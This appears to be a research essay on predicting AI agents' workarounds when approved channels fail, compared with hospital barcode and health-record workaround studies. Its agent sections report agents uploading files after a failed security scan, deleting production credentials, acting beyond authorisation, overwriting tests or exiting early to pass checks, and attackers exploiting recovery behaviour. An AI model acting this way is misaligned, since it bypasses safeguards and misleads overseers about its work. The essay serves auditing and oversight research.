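# Predicting the workarounds AI agents invent when the proper channel is missing

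## Tools, sanctioned channels and workarounds

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools and reading the results. The tools may search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or send a payment. Sometimes the approved way to take a step is missing or broken, and the agent uses something else instead. Researchers who study hospitals call this a workaround, and they have long observed clinicians using workarounds, for example with barcode scanners. In experiments, some AI agents have uploaded a file even though the security scan required beforehand had failed. An organisation about to deploy an agent will want to know in advance which workarounds it will use.

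### How an agent works

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a "harness", the ordinary program code wrapped around the model. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The harness reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. This cycle of thought, action and observation repeats until the agent finishes or gives up.

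*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Once the user agrees, it reads the policy and continues with the task.

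Nobody specified that sequence in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the loop as what separates an agent from a fixed workflow. When the hotel charge was rejected, an ordinary script would have halted or followed whatever branch its programmer had provided. An agent reads the rejection as one more result before taking its next step. Van Duijn and colleagues write that after a failed call, the agent can correct the inputs and call again, try a different tool, or tell the user about the failure. Developers encourage this. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, they should pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. A workaround can therefore come from the same recovery behaviour that lets an agent correct a mistyped date, without any malfunction in the agent.

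### The tool inventory and what lies beyond it

An agent has to know that a tool exists before it can call it. Under MCP, a program requests a list of tools from a server. Each entry has a name, a specification of the inputs and most likely a plain-language description, and some have notes on how the tool behaves. All the entries an agent has, together with their permissions, make up its tool inventory. The inventory understates what the agent can do, even though it is the natural document to consult on that question.

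A single entry in an agent's list of tools can give it access to many things. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) explains that, through tools such as one that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), an agent may affect files, running programs, network connections, logged-in browser sessions, stored passwords and access tokens, cloud services, code repositories and its own long-term memory. An agent running on a company's cloud server also often gets whatever access that server has, including any keys in the server's settings. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls this "ambient authority". An agent's access can also grow during a run, since a tool may return a link to a file or record. The Model Context Protocol documentation states that such links need not appear in the MCP server's own list of resources.

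Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's "effective authority" as every operation it can perform on each resource at a given moment, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. *Reachable resources*, a term with nearly the same meaning, are everything the agent can read, change or use, whether or not anybody listed them. Their example is a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting site GitHub with an old-style access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open.

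An agent may be able to reach a resource without having permission to use it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* and add that permission for one path to a goal need not cover another. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from a set of records, which it can process locally or send to a hosted service. The report may come out the same either way, but using the hosted service gives another organisation the records.

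### Sanctioned channels, and how they go missing

A sanctioned channel is the approved way to do something. Some channels are for acting, such as the expense system or an upload tool, but an agent also needs one for asking permission. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens what the agent may do. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block".

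Other channels let an agent report a problem or stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. Under its rules, an agent that depends on a tool that keeps failing should report the failure and state that it cannot complete the task, or at least label the parts of its output that nobody can verify. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, hold that stopping is the correct result, not a failure, if no safe route remains or somebody has withdrawn the agent's authority. In a chat window, reporting and stopping require no extra setup, because the model writes a sentence and a person reads it. An agent on an unattended overnight job may have no reader, so somebody has to build these channels deliberately.

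Any of the four can be absent, can fail, or can refuse. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| Channel | Absent | Failing | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | The inventory has no upload tool | The upload tool times out | The upload tool rejects the file |
| Asking permission | The agent has no way to put a question to anyone | The question goes out and no answer comes | The reviewer answers no |
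| Reporting a problem | No log, ticket queue or contact exists | The ticket system returns an error | The ticket system rejects the report as out of scope |
| Stopping | The agent has no way to end the run early | The stop command has no effect | The harness sends the agent back to finish |

Hospital software fails in the same three ways. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, filmed and interviewed 47 staff at a Dutch university hospital and found 15 reasons for working around the electronic record. These included missing options, such as a menu that offered 2.5 or 5 mg of prednisone when a doctor wanted to enter 3.75 mg, a system that crashed or slowed down, and required fields for data that neither the clinician nor the patient had.

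A *block* is the point at which a channel is absent, fails or refuses while the goal remains. The difference between these three cases matters because an agent can learn nothing about its user's wishes from a time-out, but a good deal from a reviewer's "no". An agent that carries on by another route after a "no" is overriding a person's decision.

### What counts as a workaround

The term "workaround" was used loosely for years. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that only 17 defined the term, so it provided its own definition. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) quotes that definition almost word for word. It describes workarounds as actions that may depart from the procedure an organisation has set or intended. They "circumvent or temporarily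 'fix' an evident or perceived workflow hindrance", and people use them "in order to meet a goal or to achieve it more readily".

That definition is broad. It covers hindrances that exist only in the worker's understanding ("perceived") and shortcuts past procedures that worked, but slowly ("more readily"). For agents, it is easier to test a narrower definition, in which a workaround is a departure from the intended procedure that gets past a block to reach the goal. The tool or resource that the agent uses in place of the missing channel is the *substitute*.

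A definition of agent workarounds should include temporary adaptations to system downtime, because an outage may block an agent halfway through a job. Boonstra and colleagues exclude these adaptations, which suits their study of habits that persisted two years after a hospital installed its record system. Blijleven and colleagues do count crashes.

In the Dutch study by Boonstra and colleagues, a nurse used a record system that closes the day at 10 pm, so when she emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm, she entered the time as 9.59 pm. In Ma and colleagues' scenario, an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. When the scanning service goes down, the agent uploads the report anyway with a different tool.

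### Mistakes, hidden instructions and gamed scores

An agent can make a mistake without working around a block, for example by calling a tool that does not exist. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe other such mistakes, which they call overeager actions, in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder, and three deleted an old-looking file that held the only copy of a system's production credentials. Nothing had blocked the agents, but they misjudged how far the request went. A workaround can still rest on a mistake, as when an agent switches to a second scanner and does not notice that it is checking an outdated version of the file.

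Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model obeys and so pursues the attacker's aim. In a workaround, the agent is still pursuing the user's aim, and nobody has suggested the detour. But an attacker can also exploit workarounds. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who writes no instructions and only makes a protective service fail, for instance by using up a request allowance that several programs share. The agent then completes the attack by trying to recover from the failure.

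Agents also exceed their instructions when there is no attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents doing so. Agents took an unauthorised action in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. The ordinary pressures include much besides blocks, so the figures don't measure how often agents work around them, but they are a good reason not to rely on injection defences alone.

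Reward hacking, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it, occurs when a model raises a measured score by exploiting gaps in the measurement, without improving the outcome the score stands for. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists programming cases in which models overwrote the tests their code had to pass or ended a program early to get a passing mark. Such hacks usually leave the user with a bad program that scores well, whereas a workaround often produces what the user asked for by a route they did not approve.

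Some cases are hard to classify as either reward hacking or workarounds. The benchmark *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes agents that deliberately applied a temporary recovery to pass the checks when the task called for a durable fix. The paper classes this as reward hacking, which seems right given the agents' aim, but an engineer who did the same to get a service running again would call it a workaround. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents find weaknesses in the grading "through normal exploration while pursuing the task", and an agent could find a substitute for a missing channel in the same way.

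### When a workaround does harm

The same two operations can make a sound or a useless workaround, depending on their order. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent must back up a file before changing it, but the backup service is down. The agent can copy the file with an ordinary copying tool and then make the change, which protects the original as well as the backup service would have. If it copies the file after the change, a backup file still exists at the end, but it preserves only the altered version. A *protective condition* is something that must hold before an action is allowed. In this case, a copy of the original must exist before the change. An auditor who looks only at the finished job, or only at which tools the agent used, will miss whether this condition was met.

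Many workarounds are useful and threaten no protective condition. *Agency is the New Resilience*, from GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, describes a hypothetical agent that has to find the date of its user's college graduation. It has no access to the college's student database, so it looks through old emails, calendar entries and photographs. Most people would want an agent to do that if they had given it those sources to search.

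Test designers have not agreed on how to score workarounds. *UniACE* (2026) gives full marks to an agent that lacks a required tool but finds "a valid workaround using available tools". *AgentAbstain* counts working around a missing capability as a failure to abstain. These rules only partly conflict, because *AgentAbstain* applies its rule to tasks that cannot be done with the available tools, so any result that looks finished is suspect. Still, an agent that tends to work around missing tools could score well on one test and badly on the other.

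Nurses don't agree about workarounds either. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed and interviewed nurses in two Australian hospitals for *I know I shouldn't but …*. The nurses saw workarounds both as the trademark of an expert nurse and as unsafe departures from the rules. The researchers think that safe care for a particular patient sometimes requires a workaround.

A harmless outcome doesn't show that the agent had permission. Zhang and colleagues open with a woman who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent deletes some promotional emails, and she loses nothing she wanted, but she had asked only for suggestions. Nothing blocked the agent in this case, but the same two questions apply when an agent works around a block: did the protective conditions still hold, and did anybody authorise the workaround?

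It would be far better to identify an agent's workarounds before it runs. GitHub Next argues that agents are less unpredictable than they look because they predictably reach their goals, even though their paths vary. That is a little generous, since agents also fail, and an auditor needs to know the path too. Can anyone list an agent's workarounds in advance, given its goal and everything it can reach?

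## What hospital studies found when systems blocked the staff

Researchers have listed the workarounds nurses use in barcode medication administration, in which a nurse scans the drug and the patient before giving a dose. They made the list by watching people who were already using the workarounds, rather than by predicting them.

### The intended procedure

Hospitals use barcode systems to confirm the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Giving the drug is the last step, so staff have little chance to notice a mistake afterwards. *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2008) cites a study in which staff caught nearly half of prescribing errors before they reached the patient, but only 2% of errors made in giving the drug.

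Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe seven steps. The nurse should:

1. scan their own ID badge to open the system
2. fetch the medicines from the supply area
3. check the labels against the electronic medication record, which lists what each patient is due
4. scan the barcode on each medicine
5. scan the barcode on the patient's wristband
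6. give the medicine
7. record that the patient has had it.

The software compares the scans with the patient's orders and alerts the nurse if they do not match. The nurse can then correct the mistake, for instance by fetching the right drug, or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the system when a barcode is missing or will not scan. A central database logs every alert, override and dose.

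The override is an approved channel for exceptions. If the pharmacy sends a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order, a nurse who gives half and records why is using the override as intended. But it is also easy to misuse. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that the alerts do not physically stop anyone and that a single keystroke may dismiss one.

Even a successful scan confirms only what is on the label. In one incident, a bottle of magnesium citrate reached the ward under a pharmacy label for hydrogen peroxide. Staff scan the pharmacy label, so the system would have accepted the bottle.

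### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel and colleagues studied a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast between 2003 and 2006. They found no comprehensive list of workarounds in earlier research. Because staff often keep workarounds quiet, the researchers combined five methods.

The researchers carried out 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses at two hospitals. They interviewed 29 nurses, as well as pharmacists, nurse leaders and IT directors. Two of the researchers took part in staff meetings about the system. At the Midwestern hospital, a team that included nurses, pharmacists, engineers and physicians did a failure mode and effects analysis, mapping the process and listing how it could fail, why, and with what effect on patients. The team found 202 possible failures, 92 of them related to the barcode system. The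 researchers also analysed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals. They checked each apparent workaround against hospital policy and kept only those that somebody had observed, reported or documented.

That left 15 types of workaround. Staff omitted a step in seven, did the steps in the wrong order in one, and changed or added a step without authorisation in the other seven.

| Group | What staff did | Possible error | Methods that revealed it |
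|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Scanned a medicine without first reading its label and the medication list | Wrong drug, dose or route | Observation, hazard analysis |
| Omitted | Did not read the medication record (physicians) | Wrong drug, dose or route; poor monitoring | Interviews, hazard analysis, meetings |
| Omitted | Gave a drug without reading the instructions for giving it | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | Observation, hazard analysis |
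| Omitted | Skipped the second person's check, or confirmed it without looking | Wrong drug, dose or route | Observation, interviews, hazard analysis, meetings |
| Omitted | Did not check for new orders | Wrong drug, dose or route | Hazard analysis |
| Omitted | Did not scan the patient | Wrong patient | Observation, hazard analysis, meetings, logs |
| Omitted | Did not scan the medicine | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | Observation, hazard analysis, meetings, logs |
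| Out of order | Recorded a dose before the patient took it | Missed dose | Observation, hazard analysis, meetings |
| Unauthorised | Scanned a copy of the patient's barcode on another object | Wrong patient | Observation, interviews, hazard analysis, meetings |
| Unauthorised | Prepared and carried several patients' medicines at once | Wrong patient | Observation, hazard analysis, meetings |
| Unauthorised | Scanned a label after taking it off the medicine | Wrong drug, dose or route | Observation, interviews |
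| Unauthorised | Scanned one package several times when the dose needed several packages | Wrong drug or dose | Observation, hazard analysis, meetings |
| Unauthorised | Took the scanner to the patient and left the screen in the corridor | Wrong patient | Observation |
| Unauthorised | Gave part of a dose and recorded all of it | Wrong dose given or recorded | All five |
| Unauthorised | Muted the alarms | Wrong patient, drug, dose, route or time | Observation, interviews, hazard analysis, meetings |

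Koppel and colleagues also list 31 probable causes. Eleven are technological, such as dying batteries and alarm beeps that sound like confirmation beeps. Twelve are organisational, such as a pharmacy sending a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg dose. The other eight concern the task, the patient or the surroundings, such as an emergency, a sleeping patient or an operating room without a wireless connection. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some barcodes and made them unreadable.

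Nineteen of the 31 causes can lead a nurse to give a drug without scanning it, and a slow or difficult scanning procedure can contribute to 14 of the 15 workarounds. A hospital that removes one cause may therefore find that staff keep using the same workaround for another reason.

The logs show that nurses overrode the medication check in 31,772 of 307,698 recorded administrations (10.3%) and the patient check on 6,035 of 142,203 occasions (4.2%). Koppel and colleagues warn against reading these figures as workaround rates, because the logs hold only the reasons staff gave for overrides. A nurse can use most of the 15 workarounds without overriding anything. The recorded reasons are also often uninformative. For 24,620 of the medication overrides, more than three-quarters, the log shows only that the barcode would not scan, and not whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at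 fault.

The checks also did a lot of good. In a later year at the East Coast hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert. That is nearly four for every 1,000 times staff gave a medicine or identified a patient. Evidence on barcode systems in general is more mixed. *Information technology and medication safety* (van der Veen, 2018) cites a review in which three studies found fewer administration errors after a hospital introduced a barcode system, and a fourth found more. The reasons for the increase included poor training and workarounds.

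### From a chewed wristband to the wrong patient

Patients chew their wristbands, soak them or take them off. An intact wristband may also be hard to reach because the patient is asleep, or because the computer cart does not fit into the room and has to stay plugged in outside. The nurse still has to give the dose and record it. In the study by Koppel and colleagues, staff made extra copies of the wristband barcodes and attached them to carts, doorjambs, supply closets, clipboards and belt rings. Some wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves.

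When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband and then the drug, the software correctly reports a match because that patient is due that drug. But if the nurse then goes to the wrong bed, no alert sounds. The unusable wristband is the block, and the copy is the substitute. The protective condition, that the person about to receive the drug is the person named in the order, now depends on the nurse recognising the patient. Even if the wrong patient gets the dose, it looks the same in the log as one given correctly.

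Where staff keep a copy of a patient's wristband affects how easily the check can pass for the wrong patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes nurses who fixed a wristband to the bedside so that they could hang a new drip while the patient slept, and others who kept a second set of wristbands on a ring. The bedside copy gives a false match only if somebody else is in the bed, whereas nurses can scan the copies on a ring in any room.

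Koppel and colleagues list wrong-patient errors as a possible result of this workaround, but do not report witnessing any. None of the incidents quoted in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory involves a copied wristband, but several show what can happen without a proper scan. One nurse used a heparin flush on a patient whose history called for saline. The nurse had not scanned the bag, so the system could not give an allergy alert. Another nurse gave a morning dose of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, without scanning or recording it. A colleague saw the drug still listed as due and gave it again. Incident reports show that these errors happen, but not how often.

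### Later counts, and whether workarounds go with errors

Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital. They counted departures from policy, which include workarounds but also mistakes such as a wrong tablet in a patient's drawer. They found departures in the use of the barcode system for 140 patients (66%) when nurses dispensed the medicines and for 152 (71%) when nurses gave them.

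Nurses scanned 80% of wristbands and 71% of medicines. Of the 884 medicines, 196 had no barcode, and these made up about three-quarters of the medicines that went unscanned. Nurses scanned 625 of the 688 medicines that had a barcode, or 91%. For 11 patients, scanning stopped a nurse from giving a wrong drug.

Some nurses told Mulac and colleagues that they were scanning because somebody was watching, so ordinary practice was probably worse. The observers' presence should not have affected the dispensing results, because the previous shift had usually filled the drawers before they arrived.

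The rate at which staff depart from policy in one hospital does not reliably predict the rate in another. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (2018) compared 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts with each trust's own policy. Staff departed from policy in 961 of them (47.9%), but the rate ranged from 9.9% in one trust to 100% in another. Differences between the policies may explain part of that range, since the same behaviour is more likely to be a deviation under a stricter policy.

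In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) studied 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients at Dutch hospitals. About two-thirds involved a workaround. In 36% of those cases the nurse did not scan at all, and in 28% the nurse did not scan the patient because there was no wristband. The odds of a medication error were about three times as high with a workaround as without one (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

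That is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the workarounds caused the errors. In 78% of the errors, the patient missed a dose. Skipping the system could well cause missed doses, because a nurse who never opens the list of due medicines may overlook one. But a nurse with too many patients may both skip scans and miss doses.

The same observations give some support to the second explanation. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, found that the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer, and 3.60 times as high in the evening round as in the morning. The nurses' experience made no significant difference. Statistical adjustment can remove the effect of workload only as far as researchers have measured it, and patients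 per nurse is a crude measure of how difficult an evening is. The nurses knew somebody was observing them but not exactly what the observers were recording, which strengthens the data.

Some of the causes that Koppel and colleagues and Mulac and colleagues list are better established than others. A missing barcode is certainly a cause, because nobody can scan a barcode that isn't there. Dissatisfaction with slow software is less certain, because it is the staff's own explanation and they might have skipped the scan anyway. Neither study measured harm to patients, so their findings can't be used to rank the causes by how dangerous they are.

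### Messages the record had no place for

Electronic health records often lack a suitable field for what a clinician needs to tell a colleague. In a study by Blijleven and colleagues, a doctor who could not order 3.75 mg of prednisone ordered 2.5 mg and typed the real dose into several text fields. The doctor was "one hundred percent sure" that this would sooner or later cause a medication error, because a colleague might read only the order. The software could have handled the dose, but hospital policy limited the menu to what the pharmacy had in stock.

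Staff also wanted to make sure that colleagues saw important information. The field for discharge criteria appears as soon as anyone opens a patient's record, so doctors and nurses put their messages there. The message was lost when somebody later entered actual discharge criteria. Other clinicians entered the information in the record and also wrote it on paper for the next person. Blijleven and colleagues judged that misusing the field saved time but made care less safe, whereas the paper note took extra time and had a negligible effect on safety. The note only duplicated what was already in the record, which would explain the difference in safety.

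Workarounds spread between colleagues. Doctors wanted to add comments to their patient lists, and one heard that the neonatal unit had a field for this, hidden in a menu. Other departments soon copied the workaround, which annoyed the neonatal staff because they thought it polluted their records.

In a second Dutch hospital, Boonstra and colleagues found 11 workarounds that had become lasting habits. A member of the support staff had seen physicians type notes into a general comment field during meetings between specialties, because the record had no better option. Physicians also clicked "start patient visit" before the patient arrived, because they could not order blood tests until a visit had begun. Placing the order also started billing, so a patient who never turned up could receive an invoice.

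The form of a workaround depended on what staff could still use. Staff at other hospitals had bypassed the ordering screens by writing orders on paper. Blijleven and colleagues found nobody doing this at the hospital they studied, which no longer accepted paper orders. Clinicians there typed into the wrong fields instead. They still used paper for reminders, graphs and notes during examinations, which the ban did not cover.

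The mix of workarounds also changed over time. In the first months, many arose because staff didn't know how to use the record, and these became rarer as staff learned. Others, such as those caused by menus that were too coarse or too detailed, then became more prominent. An auditor who visited only in the first weeks would misjudge which workarounds last.

### Workarounds that protected patients

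Some workarounds are sensible. Koppel and colleagues mention nurses who skipped scanning to give urgent drugs, and they question a rule that makes staff wake patients to scan their wristbands. In the study by Blijleven and colleagues, a physician who was unsure about an order for an allergy test asked a colleague to check the draft. This was safer, but the patient had to go home and phone later for an appointment. Other clinicians wrote keywords on paper during visits to keep eye contact with patients, then typed up the notes afterwards. The researchers judged that this made care more effective but less efficient.

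*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (2018) reports that some nurses in English hospitals gave patients fluids that nobody had yet prescribed when no doctor was available. Several others thought a prescription was inaccurate and gave a corrected version without first getting the order changed. In one case the prescription was unusual but correct, and a call to the prescriber would have caught the nurse's mistake. That nurse presumably meant as well as the others did, so good intentions don't show which corrections are safe.

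Workarounds often benefit one person while putting another at risk. Nurses and doctors told Boonstra and colleagues that they closed warning pop-ups without reading them, because the pop-ups appeared constantly and interrupted conversations with patients. This saves the clinician time, but the patient may never be asked the allergy question that the pop-up was meant to prompt.

The evidence for the benefits of workarounds is weaker than the evidence for their risks, and consists mostly of judgements by staff and researchers about particular cases. Van der Veen and colleagues counted medication errors, so their study would not show when a patient got an urgent drug sooner because a nurse skipped a scan.

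### Recurring causes, and the methods that found the workarounds

An auditor could have predicted many of one hospital's problems from a report on another. Koppel and colleagues in the United States and, more than a decade later, Mulac and colleagues in Norway both found missing barcodes, flat batteries, carts too bulky for patients' rooms, software that needed too many clicks, and unbarcoded medicines from patients' homes. Missing wristbands were common in the Dutch hospitals too. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of 11 studies from six countries, also reports problems with barcodes on drugs and wristbands, inflexible systems and distractions at work. For health records, *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) uses studies from 2010 to 2021 to revise a framework for analysing workarounds.

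An auditor can find many of these causes before anyone watches a nurse at work, by counting the drugs that arrive without a barcode, checking whether the carts fit through the doorways, and comparing the dose menu with the doses doctors prescribe.

Finding the workarounds is harder, and the number found depends heavily on the method. Of the 15 types that Koppel and colleagues identified, the override logs revealed only three, interviews six and staff meetings ten. Observation and hazard analysis each revealed 13, and together they revealed all 15.

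Those two methods missed different kinds of workaround. Observation missed the physicians who did not read the medication record and the nurses who did not check for new orders. Both are failures to look at something, which an observer can easily overlook. The hazard analysis missed the labels that nurses had taken off their medicines and the scanner that went into the room without its screen. A team going through the procedure in a meeting room might well not think of such physical improvisations. The team's 13 should not all count as predictions, because some of its members already used or managed the system and may have been describing what they had seen.

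Interviews can reveal workarounds that brief observation misses. Boonstra and colleagues watched six people for about an hour each and never saw anyone ignore a pop-up, but five clinicians mentioned it in interviews. Any method that compares practice with policy may still miss some workarounds. Koppel and colleagues suspected that a few had become "best practices" before their study, which would not have counted them.

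## Why people work around a block, and what carries over to AI agents

To predict a workaround before anyone has seen it, an auditor needs to know how workarounds come about. An auditor who can explain where or why they will arise may still not know which form they will take. For example, hospital managers might correctly expect workarounds wherever the pharmacy delivers late, but not know whether nurses will borrow another patient's drug or override the dispensing cabinet.

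### From obstacle to workaround

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) gives the most general explanation, drawing on more than 300 articles about workplaces that included hospitals, call centres, a paper mill and social-work offices. A workaround has four preconditions: an established way of working, a goal, something a worker might see as an obstacle, and the ability to imagine and carry out an alternative.

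A worker sees a need for a workaround, thinks of possible ones, and either drops the idea or chooses one, carries it out and faces the consequences. The worker's knowledge limits which options come to mind. The risk that a manager will notice, the rewards and the worker's ethics affect which option seems worthwhile. The consequences may reach other departments, for instance when the worker enters false data that they later rely on.

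One of Alter's examples is a hotel chain that limited email attachments to 2 or 4 MB and blocked social networks on its staff network. Hotel managers and marketing staff needed large attachments and social networks to keep in touch with customers, and they got around the same restrictions in different ways. Some used mobile devices to get onto the much faster guest network. One marketing manager paid for a private network connection and worked from home, with the boss's tacit support.

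Alter's steps are easy to extend into a causal chain: a person has a goal, meets a block, looks for a substitute, weighs its drawbacks, acts, and repeats the action when the same block returns.

### The goal and the block

Nurses often meet blocks. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses in nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. Tucker and Edmondson recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicines for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something else got in the way. In 91% of the problems, information or materials had failed to reach the nurse properly.

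*Workarounds* (Savage, Halbesleben and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern from a project that ran from 2007 to 2009. It defines workarounds as improvised changes that staff make to deal with blocks in their work. The researchers interviewed 58 intensive-care nurses in four American hospitals, mapped how each hospital gave medicines, and marked the barriers on the maps. Many of the barriers involved the pharmacy, such as a fax that never arrived or an order that nobody had filled. Changes to a patient's orders were especially likely to cause trouble.

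The block is therefore the link that best predicts where workarounds will arise. An auditor can mark each point in a procedure where the worker depends on another department. This will miss some blocks, because a worker may also treat a working safety check as an obstacle. In the studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed, nurses were more likely to work around requirements they thought unimportant or not useful.

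Commitment to their patients makes nurses reluctant to stop when something blocks their work, whatever the block is. Tucker and Edmondson reject the idea that the nurses they watched were lazy or incompetent. Nine of the ten nurses they followed for a full shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes, to finish caring for their patients.

A process with few blocks can still be unsafe. In one of the hospitals that Savage and colleagues studied, some of the barriers were pharmacy paperwork that made the process safer. A hospital that abolished such paperwork would eliminate the workarounds to it, but its patients might be worse off.

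### Looking for a substitute and weighing the costs

A nurse on a night shift in a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit. Nurses at other hospitals told Tucker and Edmondson that they often had missing supplies sent over by taxi. In both cases, the nurses used something within reach that they already knew about.

The workarounds people devise depend heavily on what they know. In an example from Alter, some engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the pipes as though they would run cold. A newcomer with the same software and the same goal might never have thought of this. Alter also expects workarounds to create more new problems when the people who devise them don't understand why the procedure exists.

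The search therefore limits the forms a workaround can take, and workers weigh the drawbacks when picking one. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014), a multiple case study, also concludes that employees weigh risks against benefits. The drawbacks can be social. For 42% of the problems that Tucker and Edmondson recorded, nurses asked somebody they were close to for help, rather than the person best placed to fix the cause. This protected their reputation for coping and spared them encounters with bad-tempered physicians or managers.

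The drawbacks of each option also change while a worker waits. The intensive-care nurses often began by phoning or faxing the pharmacy again, which Savage and colleagues call rework. If repeated calls didn't work, some nurses overrode the dispensing cabinet. Waits ranged from 10 minutes to two hours, and nurses tended to start rework or a workaround regardless of how long the wait was.

An easy approved option can make a workaround unnecessary. Two of the four hospitals had pharmacists attached to intensive care, but only one had its pharmacist on the unit. Nurses there usually responded to a barrier by asking the pharmacist. The two hospitals differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the pharmacist's location made the difference, but that explanation is plausible and easy to test.

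### Acting, and doing it again

The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study responded to 93% of problems by doing only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. In the other 7%, they drew someone's attention to the cause, and the researchers counted even mentioning it to somebody responsible. In one of these cases, a cancer nurse received a sleeping child on a specialised intensive-care bed that should have stayed in its own unit. She returned the bed and also phoned the other unit's manager to explain what had happened, beginning by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

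Tucker and Edmondson attribute this silence partly to qualities that hospitals value. Nurses take personal responsibility for solving problems, their units have no spare staff time, and managers leave them to work independently. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone. Most also found it satisfying to work around an obstacle.

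The result is a feedback loop. A quick fix removes the obstacle for now but leaves the cause, so the problem returns. Each fix takes time that the nurse could have spent reporting the cause, and the nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to these fixes. Over months, the effort also contributes to exhaustion, which makes reporting even less likely. The loop supports a fairly strong prediction that the next workaround will occur in the same place as the last one.

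A repeated workaround can also change what people want. Savage and colleagues describe two nurses who regularly overrode the dispensing cabinet to get morphine for immediate pain relief. Later the nurses requested morphine for their patients because they knew they could get it by overriding the cabinet, so the workaround had begun to influence treatment.

Workarounds can also cause further workarounds. A nurse who borrows another patient's medicine bypasses several safety checks, and then has to do extra charting and explain the missing dose to the pharmacy. Alter mentions a factory where engineers introduced a temporary manual procedure because of problems with a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on the procedure and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never fully used the machine's capabilities.

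### The SEWA framework

The Sociotechnical EHR Workaround Analysis framework (SEWA) gives hospitals a standard way to describe workarounds in electronic health records (EHRs). Blijleven and colleagues published it in 2019, using about 200 hours of recordings from their study of a Dutch university hospital. An analyst records the reason for each workaround, its attributes, whom it affects, and its impact.

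SEWA groups the reasons for workarounds by source, such as the person, the technology, the task or the organisation. This helps a hospital choose a remedy. For example, training won't help a doctor who can't enter a dose because of a policy on the menu. In their 2017 study, Blijleven and colleagues suggest training when a workaround comes from a lack of knowledge, redesigning the software when the cause is technical, and reviewing policy when it is organisational.

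For the 2022 revision of the framework, Blijleven and colleagues searched five databases, found 737 records and kept 62 studies. They excluded studies of barcode systems for giving medicines.

| What the analyst records | Original framework | Added in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | 15 reasons, including poor usability, missing options and habits learned from colleagues | Seven more: distrust of the system, poor data quality, data that users cannot combine, systems that cannot exchange data, actions forced by the software, complex tasks, and a fast-paced environment |
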